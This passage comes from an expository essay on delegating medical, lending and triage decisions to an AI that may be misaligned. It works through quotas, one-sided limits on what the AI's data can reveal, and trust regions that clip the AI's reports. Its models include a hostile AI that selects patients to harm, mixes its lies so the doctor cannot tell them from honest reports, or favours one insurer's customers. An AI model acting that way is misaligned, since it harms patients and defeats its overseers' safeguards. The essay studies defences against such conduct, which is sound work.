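The hospital still doesn't know how the records relate to benefit. But for any set of records it might hand over, it knows a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on a patient's chance of benefiting, whatever that patient's records contain. If the bounds are 0 and 1, the records might settle the question for every patient, while if both bounds equal p, the AI learns nothing from them beyond the group's average. The model assumes that the possible records are varied enough for the hospital to choose any bounds on either side of p. For given bounds,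 the frontier doesn't depend on how many kinds of patient the records distinguish, so the amount of data doesn't matter in itself.

### Three units of gain for one of loss

For the group with p = 4/9, a hospital with η = 5/8 ignores the AI if a quota is its only tool. Suppose the hospital now gives the AI records with bounds of 1/3 and 1, and sets a quota of 1/6.

In an example with 18 patients, eight would benefit from treatment and the quota is three. In the best case, the records identify three patients who are certain to benefit, and the AI treats them, for a payoff of 3/18. Five of the other 15 would also benefit, so each of the 15 has a 1/3 chance of benefiting, the lowest that the bounds allow. A misaligned AI can do the most harm by treating three of these 15, which on average helps one and harms two, for a payoff of −1/18.

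The pair is therefore (−1/18, 1/6), so the hospital's best-case gain is three times its worst-case loss. A coin toss between full reliance under a quota and ignoring the AI would have the same worst-case loss but a best-case gain of only 1/18. The Hurwicz score is 1/36, compared with 0 for ignoring the AI and −1/9 for full reliance with unrestricted records.

The misaligned AI is as hostile as before, but it can no longer find patients whom the treatment is sure to harm, so the treatment succeeds a third of the time even with its worst selection. An aligned AI now helps three patients, down from the eight it could have helped with unrestricted records. But the harm from a misaligned AI falls from eight units to one. The design beats the coin because it reduces harm by a larger fraction than it reduces help.

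Adding a fourth place would lower both payoffs, because even an aligned AI would have to fill it with someone whose chance is 1/3. In general, an aligned AI has the most scope when the quota is (p − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), the largest share of the group that can have the highest chance, u.

### Why the limits are one-sided

For p below 1/2, and as long as this quota is at most 1/2, the exchange rate is (2u − 1)/(1 − 2ℓ). The numerator is the expected gain from treating a patient with the most favourable possible record. The denominator is the expected loss from treating one with the least favourable. Here are four choices of bounds for the group with p = 4/9:

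| Bounds on the chance of benefit | Quota | Worst case | Best case | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4/9 | −4/9 | 4/9 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 7/18 | −7/36 | 7/36 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 5/9 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/6 | 3 |

Bounds equally far from 1/2, such as 1/4 and 3/4, only shorten the old straight line, as Fudenberg and Liang already noted in the September 2025 version. The hospital could have reached the same point with a smaller quota.

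Bounds of 1/3 and 5/9 mean that the records can't move a patient's chance more than 1/9 from the average in either direction. These limits are worse than no limits at all, because they shrink the best-case gain by a factor of eight and the worst-case loss by a factor of less than three. The most promising patients are now barely worth treating, while the least promising are still well below 1/2. For every p below 1/2, limits of equal width around the average push the exchange rate below 1. Coarsening the data or adding noise will therefore make delegation a worse deal if it weakens good and bad news equally.

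Raising the upper bound helps whether the AI is aligned or misaligned. When the records can identify patients who are certain to benefit, an aligned AI achieves more with fewer treatments, and a smaller quota leaves a misaligned AI fewer treatments to misuse. Raising the lower bound makes the worst selection less harmful, but it requires hiding more of the patients who would benefit among those who wouldn't. The hospital therefore sets u = 1 and adjusts only ℓ. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that what the AI can learn about matters more than how much it can learn.

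When p is above 1/2, the roles reverse: the default is to treat everyone, and the AI picks out the patients to spare. The records should be allowed to show that treatment is certain to harm a patient, but not that it is certain to help. Suppose p = 7/10 and the bounds are 0 and 7/8. Of 40 patients, 28 would benefit, and the quota of 4/5 leaves eight untreated. In the best case, the records identify eight patients whom the treatment would harm, and the AI spares them. Among the other 32, the treatment helps 28, or seven in eight. A misaligned AI withholds treatment from eight of these 32, which denies seven people a benefit and saves one from harm. Compared with the default payoff of 0.4, the hospital gains 0.2 in the best case and loses 0.15 in the worst, a gain-to-loss rate of 4/3.

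### Choosing the lower bound

With u = 1, the quota is (p − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). Each treatment pays 1 in the best case and 2ℓ − 1 in the worst. For p below 1/2, the Hurwicz score is therefore

(p − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ) − 2η(p − ℓ).

Raising ℓ reduces the first term, which is the best-case payoff, and also reduces the penalty in the second. The two effects balance where (1 − ℓ)² = (1 − p)/(2η), so the best lower bound is

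ℓ = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)).

The formula applies when η is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). Below this range, the hospital leaves the records unrestricted, since ℓ can't be negative. Above it, ℓ reaches p, so the records are uninformative and the hospital ignores the AI. In September 2025, Fudenberg and Liang had the same formula for a model in which the AI reported probabilities and there was no quota, but they could prove it only for p up to 1/3. With a quota, it holds for every p below 1/2. For p above 1/2, the hospital sets ℓ = 0 and u = √(p/(2η)), for η between p/2 and 1/(2p).

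For p = 4/9, the range runs from 0.28 to 0.90:

| η | Lower bound | Quota | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.28 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 and above | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With limits on the records, a small change in η leads to a small change in the design, so the design no longer switches abruptly at η = 1/2, as it does under a quota alone.

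The pairs in the table lie on a curve. At a quota of r, the best-case payoff is r and the worst-case payoff is −r(r + 1 − 2p)/(1 − r). The curve meets the straight line at both ends, where r is 0 or p, and lies above it in between. Fudenberg and Liang write in the April 2026 version that the full frontier has the same two endpoints as with unrestricted records.

The three-to-one rate in the first example is an average, measured from no reliance. For p = 4/9, the rate along the curve starts at 9, falls to 5/3 at the pair (−1/18, 1/6), and reaches about 0.38 at full reliance. The hospital with η = 5/8 stops at that pair because its threshold, η/(1 − η), is 5/3.

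The starting rate comes from the case where the lower bound is just below p. The records can then identify a few sure successes but give almost no information about anyone else. An aligned AI gains 1 for each patient it treats. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat people who are close to average, and treating an average patient loses 1 − 2p, which is 1/9 here.

### Which groups to delegate

That explanation also determines the order in which the hospital should hand over its groups. Treating or sparing an average patient against the default costs 2|p − 1/2|, so the starting rate is highest in groups where p is close to 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a hospital choosing both its quotas and its records relies on the AI in the groups nearest to 1/2 and ignores it in the rest. As η rises, it withdraws from the farthest groups first. Reliance on the AI in a group ends at

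η = 1/(1 + 2|p − 1/2|).

| Age | p | η at which limits begin | η at which reliance ends | Starting exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

With unrestricted records, all three groups switched at η = 1/2. The hospital also stood to lose the most from a misaligned AI in the youngest group, 0.44 compared with 0.1 in the oldest. With limited records, the youngest group is the one where even a very cautious hospital delegates, because ℓ can't exceed p. In a group where one patient in ten benefits, the hospital can never guarantee that a misaligned AI's choices will succeed more than a tenth of the time.

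The rule is easy to apply in one respect, since the order depends only on success rates that the hospital already knows. It does not account for the size of the groups or how much an aligned AI could achieve in them, so a small group with a success rate near 1/2 comes before a large group with a rate farther from 1/2.

#### Kinks and curves

Two things keep the frontier from being a straight line. One is that exchange rates differ between groups. If an outside body has set the bounds and the hospital can change only its quotas, each group contributes a straight segment. The hospital's combined frontier joins these segments, steepest first, with a kink where one group's segment meets the next.

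For example, if the bounds are fixed at the values that are best for η = 1/2, the exchange rates are about 2.0 for the youngest group, 1.5 for the middle one and 1.1 for the oldest. As η rises, a hospital that can adjust only its quotas drops the oldest group at 0.53, the middle group at 0.60 and the youngest at 0.67. Between these values its choice doesn't change, because a range of weights leads to the same kink. If the three segments had the same slope, as they do with unrestricted records, the kinks would disappear.

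The other source is the choice of bounds, which produces a curve even with a single group. Each value of η has its own best bounds, and each set of bounds has its own frontier made of straight pieces. The full frontier is the outer edge of all these frontiers. New groups don't create kinks in it, because the hospital starts with a quota close to the default and relaxes it gradually.

So a hospital that delegates some groups but not others may be responding only to kinks. It gets the smooth response to η shown earlier only if it can change what the AI knows.

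### Regret on the curve

Fudenberg and Liang use only the Hurwicz criterion, but minimax regret can be derived from their formulas with a short calculation. For p below 1/2, the regret is again the worst-case loss in one extreme case and p minus the best-case payoff in the other.

Setting the two regrets equal gives a lower bound of p/2 and a quota of p/(2 − p). For p = 4/9, the lower bound is 2/9, the quota is 2/7 and the payoff pair is (−10/63, 2/7). The regret is 10/63, or about 0.159, in both cases, compared with 0.222 under a quota alone. Randomising between designs can't reduce the regret further, because the frontier curves outward and any mixture of two points on it lies inside it.

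The improvement is much smaller in lopsided groups. At p = 1/10, the regret falls only from 0.050 to 0.047, because a lower bound of 1/20 does little to restrain a misaligned AI.

The curve also determines how to divide reliance on the AI among the groups. With quotas alone, minimax regret fixed only the total. The best division now equalises the marginal exchange rate across the groups. If the three age groups are equally large, the hospital sets a lower bound of 0.24 for the youngest group and 0.03 for the oldest, and an upper bound of 0.85 for the middle one. Its overall regret is about 0.110, compared with 0.141 under quotas alone.

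Maximin still rejects the AI. When p is below 1/2, ℓ is also below 1/2, so a misaligned AI can always choose patients who are more likely to suffer than to benefit. Any positive quota therefore has a negative worst case. In the exceptional group with p exactly 1/2, the starting rate is infinite and reliance ends only at η = 1, but even there maximin does not rank the AI above the default.

### Whether a hospital can know the bounds

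All of these gains require the unusual situation in which the hospital is confident that no pattern in the records picks out patients with less than, say, a 1/3 chance of benefiting, but does not know which patterns pick out the patients who do benefit.

Statisticians have studied a similar gap in knowledge under the name *ecological inference*, which means drawing conclusions about individuals or subgroups from data on a whole population. Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, considers clinicians who want to predict outcomes from two sets of patient traits but often have good evidence on only one of them. Sometimes the sizes of the subgroups and the overall success rate are enough to give a range. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) credits Duncan and Davis (1953) with the formula. If a share s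 of the group carries a marker, the success rate among carriers lies between

max(0, (p − (1 − s))/s) and min(1, p/s).

If p = 4/9 and one patient in six carries a marker, the formula gives a success rate of at least 1/3 for the non-carriers. Eight of 18 patients benefit, so even if all three carriers are among them, five of the other 15 must benefit too. This is the lower bound in the opening example, and the hospital needs no further assumption to get it. For the carriers, the success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Treatment might harm every carrier, in which case a misaligned AI would treat the carriers and the payoff would be −1/6. The hospital must rule this out by assumption.

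*Bounded variation* assumptions limit how far one rate can differ from another. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022) finds that the subgroup results in published trials usually leave wide ranges for individual patients, sometimes too wide to be informative, and proposes such assumptions to narrow them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) notes that the size of the chosen constants determines how informative the assumptions are, and that a tight combination may contradict the data. According to *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025), the mathematics is generally straightforward, but judging an assumption's credibility, which depends on the context, may not be.

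The usual form of the assumption is also unsuited to this problem, because it limits the difference in both directions. In the September version, Fudenberg and Liang suggest that a hospital might expect a patient's social media data to move the predicted need for treatment only slightly, up or down. That is plausible, but it sets equal limits above and below the average, and limits of that kind made the exchange rate worse than 1.

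#### Knowing only the direction

A hospital may find it easier to judge the direction of an effect than its size. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) replaces assumptions about size with assumptions about direction. In the marker example, it would be enough to know that carriers benefit at least as often as non-carriers. The carriers' success rate is then at least 4/9, the non-carriers' is at least 1/3, and the required bound holds.

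The same knowledge also makes the AI unnecessary, because a hospital that knows the direction can treat all the carriers itself. In the worst case, the marker means nothing and the result is (1/6)(−1/9), or −1/54. The best case is still 1/6. Using the AI has the same best case but a lower worst case, −1/18.

The AI is more useful when there are many candidate signs and the hospital believes that none of them is strong evidence against treatment, but can't tell which are evidence for it. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of cardiac ablation, a procedure that treats irregular heart rhythms. A doctor might believe that certain patterns of episodes could show clearly that a patient needs it, but that no pattern could show clearly that a patient doesn't. A specialist could defend such a belief about a short list of well-understood measurements. It is much harder to defend for medical images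 or free-text notes, where a capable AI is used because it may find signals nobody suspected, and some of those could indicate harm. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their bounds are abstract, and suggest that future work derive them from the statistical properties of the records.

The quota still limits the loss if the bound is wrong. If the hospital sets a quota of 1/6 believing that ℓ = 1/3, but the true lower bound is 0, the pair becomes (−1/6, 1/6), which is on the old straight line. The worst-case loss is three times what the hospital expected, but no greater than it would be under the same quota with unrestricted records. At η = 5/8, the design is still better than ignoring the AI as long as the true bound is above 1/5.

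### Choosing how common a marker is

In the main model, Nature decides how many patients have each kind of record. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the frontier stays the same if the hospital decides this instead, for instance by giving the AI only a marker that a sixth of the group carries. The hospital would choose the same distribution as a friendly Nature would.

The result also shows an oddity in how the model measures payoffs. Suppose the hospital picks a marker that a sixth of the patients carry, with bounds of 1/3 and 1 on the treatment's success rate among carriers, and treats every carrier without consulting an AI. The payoff is 1/6 if the treatment succeeds for every carrier and −1/18 if it succeeds for only a third of them, the same two payoffs as with the AI.

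The AI appears to add nothing because the best case assumes the most favourable facts, including that the hospital's guess about the marker is right. In practice, an aligned AI is valuable because it knows which patients to pick when the hospital would have guessed wrong. Neither the worst-case nor the best-case payoff includes this benefit. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways of limiting an AI than for judging whether the hospital needs one, at least until it treats uncertainty about the facts separately from uncertainty about alignment.

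### Unequal stakes

The main results still hold if a harmful treatment does more harm than a useful one does good, but the threshold changes. If success brings a gain of G and failure a loss of L, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds T = L/(L + G) instead of 1/2. Each group's frontier is still a straight segment for fixed bounds, and the best bounds are still one-sided.

The order of the groups changes more. Fudenberg and Liang rank them from smallest to largest by (T − p)/(1 − p) when p is below the threshold and by (p − T)/p when it is above. They leave out groups with p between 1/2 and T, which need a separate analysis. Each denominator is the furthest a patient's chance can move in the direction that would change the hospital's decision.

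Suppose failure loses 2 and success gains 1, so T = 2/3, and compare a group with p = 0.40 to one with p = 0.95. The p = 0.40 group is slightly closer to the threshold, at a distance of 0.27 compared with 0.28, but the p = 0.95 group comes first because it has the lower score, 0.30 compared with 0.44. By the same formulas, the hospital relies on the AI up to η = 0.70 in the p = 0.95 group and only up to η = 0.56 in the p = 0.40 group. An aligned AI avoids a loss of 2 for each patient it spares from treatment in the p = 0.95 group, but gains only 1 for each patient it finds to treat in the p = 0.40 group.

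### Would partial alignment also bend the line?

Limits on information bend the frontier while the misaligned AI remains as hostile as possible. Fudenberg and Liang leave open whether it would also bend for a partly aligned AI. One difficulty, which they mention in a footnote to the September version, is that their argument reduces any set of records to a single yes-or-no marker, and this step doesn't carry over to a partly aligned AI.

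A small calculation suggests that the line can bend even when the AI has unrestricted records and faces only a quota. Suppose the AI can tell from the records which eight of the 18 patients in the earlier example would benefit, but it may be biased towards one insurer's customers. Nine of the patients are customers, and four of those nine would benefit. The biased AI gives a weight of less than 1/3 to the hospital's payoff and the rest to treating these customers. It fills its first four places with the customers who would benefit and the next five with the customers whom the treatment would harm, before it treats anyone else.

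With a quota of eight, the biased AI helps four patients and harms four, for a payoff of 0, while an aligned AI gets 8/18. With a quota of four, either AI gets 4/18. If the AI is biased, choosing at random between no reliance and a quota of eight gives a payoff of 0 whatever the odds, so the quota of four does better. Even a hospital using the maximin criterion would now delegate four places. If the biased AI gives the hospital's payoff a weight above 1/3, it chooses the same eight patients as an aligned AI, and the larger quota does no harm.

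This depends on the hospital knowing roughly what the other goal is. If that goal happened to favour the patients the treatment harms, the original problem would return. But the example fits a more general finding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every problem to an AI system requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that the principal can't.

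## Advice from an AI that may be misaligned

A principal can also keep every decision and take only advice from the AI. The principal then needs to limit how far the advice can sway the decision. Dworczak and Smolin study this problem for an AI that has information about an unknown state of the world, such as whether a patient is sick. The AI reports a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. With a known probability α, the AI is aligned and reports its true belief. Otherwise, it may report anything. The principal may also have evidence that the AI can't see.

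The principal chooses a rule for turning reports and private evidence into actions, and wants it to maximise

α × (payoff if the AI is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest payoff that any way of reporting could cause).

This is the Hurwicz criterion with η = 1 − α, and here it makes sense to read η as the probability of misalignment. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the principal knows how good the AI's information is, so the worst case covers only the AI's behavior. In the hospital model, the worst case also covered what the records might reveal.

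### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a *trust region*, a set of reports that the principal treats as the AI's honest belief. If a report falls inside the region, the principal combines it with the private evidence by Bayes' rule and takes the best action. If it falls outside, the principal moves it to the edge of the region and acts on that belief instead. A doctor whose trust region runs from 36% to 64% would treat a reported 95% chance of illness as 64%.

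The proof starts from the fact that a misaligned AI can send any report it likes, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses are available, not on which report triggers each one. Once the principal has chosen a set of responses, they can therefore match reports to responses in whatever way works best with a truthful AI, without increasing the harm a misaligned one can do. That means acting on a report at face value if the right response is in the set, and choosing the next best response if it isn't. The set never needs to include a response that is wrong for every possible belief, because some other response would do better in every state. So the principal never gains by distorting their own evidence.

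The "next best" response is the one that loses least, on average, if the report is true. Mathematicians call this loss a Bregman distance. A misaligned AI steers the principal to the trusted belief that is farthest, by the same measure, from the AI's own belief.

With more than two states, the principal can always choose a region of trusted beliefs that is in a single piece. However, the region may have to leave out some beliefs that lie between two trusted ones, because a misaligned AI could do more damage with the beliefs in between than with either of the two.

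A larger region raises the payoff from an aligned AI and lowers the payoff from a misaligned one. The size of the gain relative to the loss depends on how finely the principal can respond.

### Two actions and no evidence of one's own

Suppose a bank must accept or decline loan applications and knows nothing about them beyond the AI's reports. Declining earns 0. Half the applications are promising and would earn 6 on average, and the other half are poor and would lose 4 on average. The AI can tell which is which. Accepting only the promising ones would gain G = 3 per application received, and accepting only the poor ones would lose L = 2. Without the AI, the bank accepts every application and earns G − L = 1 per application.

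Let y be the highest probability of acceptance that any report can trigger, and x the lowest.

- An aligned AI gets promising applications accepted with probability y and poor ones with probability x, for a payoff of yG − xL.
- A misaligned AI does the reverse, for a payoff of xG − yL.

Weighting these by α and 1 − α gives

x[(1 − α)G − αL] + y[αG − (1 − α)L].

This expression is linear in x and y, which can be any two numbers with 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 1. These pairs form a triangle whose corners represent declining everyone (0, 0), accepting everyone (1, 1) and following the AI (0, 1). A linear expression always has a maximum at a corner, so the bank either follows the AI completely or does what it would have done without the AI.

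Following the AI beats accepting everyone if αG − (1 − α)L is greater than G − L, which simplifies to α > G/(L + G), or 3/5 here. If L were larger than G, the bank would decline everyone by default, and the condition would be α > L/(L + G). Dworczak and Smolin combine the two cases into one threshold, max(L, G)/(L + G), which is never below 1/2.

Both payoffs are linear in x and y, so the possible payoff pairs also form a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 3), with the hostile payoff listed first. The frontier is the straight edge from (1, 1) to (−2, 3), along which the best-case payoff rises by 2/3 of a unit for each unit the worst-case payoff falls. In general, this ratio is the smaller of L and G divided by the larger.

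Clipping, or disbelieving the most enthusiastic reports, can't help the bank, because a hostile AI needs only one report that leads to acceptance and would send that one. Clipping would make an aligned AI less able to help without limiting a misaligned one.

If an AI knows exactly which patients benefit from a treatment, then G = p and L = 1 − p, so the threshold is the larger of p and 1 − p. The same threshold applies to a hospital that relies on the AI without setting a quota. A quota improves on this by controlling how many patients the AI treats, but a principal who faces a single decision cannot do this.

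Better information can lower the threshold. The average payoff from accepting everyone, G − L, doesn't depend on the AI, so a better-informed AI must raise G and L by the same amount. If G rises to 5 and L to 4, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The bank can then follow an AI it trusts slightly less, although a misaligned one would now cost it 5 compared with its default, up from 3.

### Medical triage

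Dworczak and Smolin's main example gives the principal more room to respond. A doctor must decide whether to order more tests for a patient. An AI reads the x-ray, and the doctor interviews the patient. Beforehand, the patient is as likely to be sick as healthy. The AI and the doctor each form a belief that the patient is sick, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two beliefs are independent given the patient's condition. In the simplest version, the doctor gets 1 for a correct decision (testing a sick patient or not testing a healthy one) and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected payoff is the probability of a correct decision.

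The doctor also has just two actions, but can use a report to adjust how much evidence the interview must provide. If the doctor accepts a probability of μ from the AI, the best policy is to test whenever the interview alone suggests a probability of at least 1 − μ. A report of 0.5 leaves this cutoff at 0.5, and a report of 0.6 lowers it to 0.4.

With α = 3/4, the optimal trust region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. The doctor ignores the report outside this region, ordering no test if the interview suggests a probability below 0.36 and ordering one if it suggests a probability above 0.64. The AI can change the decision only for the 28% of patients in between.

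If the region extends a distance d on either side of 1/2, the doctor is right with probability 3/4 − d/2 − d² when the AI is misaligned and 3/4 + d/2 − d² + (2/3)d³ when it is aligned. The table gives the best region for several values of α.

| α | Trust region | Misaligned AI | Aligned AI | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 0.50 only | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
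| 0.75 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.661 | 0.802 | 0.767 |
| 0.90 | 0.24–0.76 | 0.551 | 0.824 | 0.797 |
| 0.99 | 0.08–0.92 | 0.366 | 0.833 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0–1 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The doctor begins to trust the AI's reports once α exceeds 1/2, and the range of reports the doctor accepts unchanged widens smoothly as α increases. Even at α = 0.99, the doctor treats any report below 8% as 8% and any report above 92% as 92%.

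At α = 3/4, fully trusting the AI would be worse than ignoring it. Full trust yields 0.25 with a misaligned AI and 0.833 with an aligned one, for a weighted payoff of 0.688. If the doctor had to choose between full trust and none, the AI would be worth consulting only for α above 6/7.

Clipping at 0.36 and 0.64 keeps 63% of the help that a fully trusted aligned AI would give, but only 18% of the harm that a fully trusted misaligned AI would do. A coin toss between full trust and no trust with the same worst case, 0.661, would have a best case of 0.765, compared with 0.802 for clipping. The frontier is curved, and its exchange rate, (1 − 2d)²/(1 + 4d), falls from 1 with no trust to 0 with full trust. Extreme reports cause most of the harm because a hostile AI always uses them, but an aligned AI's extreme reports still do some good after clipping.

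Dworczak and Smolin don't use minimax regret, but it can be calculated from the same formulas. The resulting region runs from about 0.42 to 0.58, with a regret of 0.048 whether or not the AI is aligned. The best coin toss between full trust and no trust has a regret of 0.071. Under maximin, the best choice is to ignore the AI, as in the hospital example.

#### Where the region lies

The region is symmetric about 1/2 because the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Dworczak and Smolin show that if the doctor instead gains r, more than 1, from testing a sick patient, the region moves up, so the doctor believes more of the high reports and fewer of the low ones. A trust region tends to include beliefs at which new information changes the principal's behavior least, and a doctor who is keen not to miss an illness reacts less to new information once illness looks likely.

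Solving their equations for α = 3/4 and r = 10 shows that the shift is slight in this example, with each edge of the region moving up by less than 0.003. The value of finding an illness greatly affects how readily the doctor orders tests, but has little effect on which reports the doctor should believe.

### Why the doctor needs no commitment

Unlike the hospital's quota, a trust region does not require a commitment in advance, because a doctor who understands how a misaligned AI would behave will want to clip its reports anyway.

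When α = 3/4, about 68% of reports above 0.64 come from an aligned AI, and the average chance of illness in those cases is 0.82. The other 32% come from a misaligned AI that thinks the patient is probably healthy, and the average chance in those cases is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.64, so a doctor who hears a report above 0.64 and applies Bayes' rule arrives at the edge of the region.

For this to hold for every report above 0.64, the misaligned AI has to mix its lies in the right proportions and send the most extreme reports especially often. It loses nothing by doing so, because the doctor treats all these reports alike. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such a balance exists whenever the AI and the principal each have finitely many possible pieces of information, and they construct it directly for the two-state case. Neither side can then gain by changing its behavior, and it doesn't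 matter who moves first. The result also provides a way to check a proposed rule. The rule is optimal if someone can find a hostile reporting strategy to which the rule is the best reply, and that strategy is also the most harmful reply to the rule.

Dworczak and Smolin nevertheless advise principals to write down the protocol beforehand. Real doctors don't always apply Bayes' rule, and they cite evidence that incorrect AI suggestions make even experienced mammogram readers less accurate. In practice, an extreme output could trigger a second reading or another test instead of being clipped.

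The protection also depends on keeping the interview hidden from the AI. If a misaligned AI knew what the doctor thought, it could limit its lies to the patients the doctor was undecided about. Dworczak and Smolin note that in their model the principal would never want to share private information with the AI.

### How much alignment is enough

Advice can be worth having only when α is above a threshold that Dworczak and Smolin call the *minimal viable alignment*. At or below this threshold, a misaligned AI can choose its lies so that no report changes the principal's belief.

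Suppose there are two states and the AI knows which is true. Its reports are worthless only if they are right exactly half the time. If α, the probability that the AI is aligned, is 1/3, a misaligned AI can achieve this by lying three times out of four. If α = 1/2, it must lie every time. Above 1/2, reports are right more often than not even if a misaligned AI always lies, so α must exceed 1/2 to guarantee that the reports are worth something.

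With three equally likely suspects, it is harder for a misaligned AI to make its advice worthless. Suppose the AI is aligned with probability α = 0.4, and that it always names the culprit if aligned and never does if misaligned. A detective who accuses whomever the AI names will be right 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess, so the advice helps even though the AI is more likely to be misaligned than aligned. The advice is worthless only if the AI's chance of naming each suspect is the same whoever is guilty. A misaligned AI can't achieve this when α is above 1/3, because the chance that the AI is aligned and names the culprit is already more than a third.

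For N states, the minimum always lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on the AI's information. If the AI has K possible beliefs, none of which is a weighted combination of the others, the minimum is exactly 1/K. The minimum can reach 1/2, however many states there are, when every possible belief has an exact opposite. In Dworczak and Smolin's example of this, the AI's beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central point, and a misaligned AI cancels each honest report by sending the same report when it holds the opposite belief. The detective's problem is easier because "suspect A did it" has no single opposite.

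More states don't necessarily make trust gradual. The detective gives up a 1/3 chance of being right in the worst case to gain 2/3 in the best, an exchange rate of 2. At α = 1/3, ignoring the AI and following it are equally good, and no other rule can do better because a misaligned AI can make the report uninformative. So no rule lies above the straight line between the two. With N suspects, the line is still straight but steeper, with an exchange rate of N − 1. The doctor's trust was gradual because the doctor could respond in small steps.

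Dworczak and Smolin conclude that in a rich enough problem, advice can be valuable even when alignment is very unlikely. But with only two actions and no private evidence, the threshold probability of alignment is at least 1/2, however many states there are. Advice may also be worth very little just above the threshold. At α = 0.6, the triage doctor's weighted payoff is only a quarter of a percentage point higher than without the AI.

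### Misaligned AIs that aren't saboteurs

One objection is that few misaligned systems would behave like the one in this model. To do the most harm, an AI has to know the truth, predict how the principal will respond to each report, and aim for the worst result. A system with a slightly wrong objective would usually do something less extreme.

Dworczak and Smolin reply that the principal can't rule out any output. They add that the assumption can also be literally true, for instance if an enemy intercepts and alters messages between allies. This explains why someone might want such a guarantee, but getting it may mean giving up too much. We can use the triage example to calculate how much.

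Suppose a misaligned AI reports numbers at random. When α = 3/4, a doctor who knew this would move every report a quarter of the way towards 1/2, so 0.95 would become 0.84 and 0.60 would become 0.575. The table gives the doctor's average payoff under each rule at that α.

| Rule | Misaligned AI reports at random | Misaligned AI does its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Clip at 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
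| Shrink every report by a quarter | 0.797 | 0.727 |

If the AI is merely unreliable, the doctor does about 1.2 percentage points worse by clipping than by shrinking. If the AI is a saboteur, shrinking is 4 points worse than clipping, and also worse than ignoring the AI. The doctor in this example therefore gives up little by guarding against sabotage. A principal with two actions and α below 1/2 gives up much more, because under the worst-case assumption they get no benefit from the AI.

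Evidence about the AI's forecasts can also make clipping unnecessary. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers decision-calibrated forecasts, which are right on average, for each action, over the cases in which they lead the principal to take that action. Individual forecasts may still be wrong, but the paper finds that the best worst-case rule is to take every forecast at face value. A misaligned AI in the triage model would be far from decision-calibrated, since only a quarter of the patients it reported as probably sick would be sick. A hospital with records of past outcomes could discover this quickly, as long as the AI behaved the same way throughout.

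#### Weighing misalignment against ability

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann and co-authors use expected payoff instead of a worst-case criterion. The principal assigns probabilities to what the AI believes and values, and delegates if doing so has the higher expected payoff. The decision then depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks.

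The finding that handing over every decision requires nearly perfect alignment rests on a theorem. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the AI believes and values. If the principal then preferred one act to another, the AI would have to prefer it too. If the two disagreed about even one pair of acts, delegating could be a mistake in some decision.

Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less of the AI. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it at some unknown price. The AI shares the principal's values but is badly underconfident. It gives rain a 60% chance when rain is certain and a 40% chance when rain is impossible. The principal should still delegate the bet, whatever the price. At a price of 0.50 for a bet that pays 1, the AI accepts only when it will rain. At 0.90, it wrongly turns down the bet when rain is certain,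 but the principal would have turned it down too.

Another example shows how misalignment can cancel out an agent's advantage in knowledge. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average. The agent learns one value that isn't in the box. If the agent shared the principal's values, delegating would raise the principal's average payoff to 2.33. But the agent's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than the principal's, with equal probability, so it sometimes opens the box when it should leave it, and sometimes the reverse. Delegating then yields 1.92 on average, slightly less than the principal would get by opening the box without the agent's help.

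Reach can have the opposite effect. If the worst option open to the agent is better than the best option open to the principal, the principal should delegate even to an agent that is trying to do harm. This is one of the few cases in which a maximin principal would use an agent. It can't arise in Dworczak and Smolin's model, where the AI only provides information. Herrmann and co-authors point out that reach can also be a reason not to delegate, since an AI with more options may have much worse ones.

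The expected-value approach lets the principal use anything they know about how an AI is likely to go wrong, but it requires a probability for every combination of beliefs and values the AI might have. Dworczak and Smolin's principal needs only one number about the AI's alignment. The doctor who shrank the reports had a precise theory of misalignment, and did worse than with no AI when that theory was wrong.

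### Can anyone know α?

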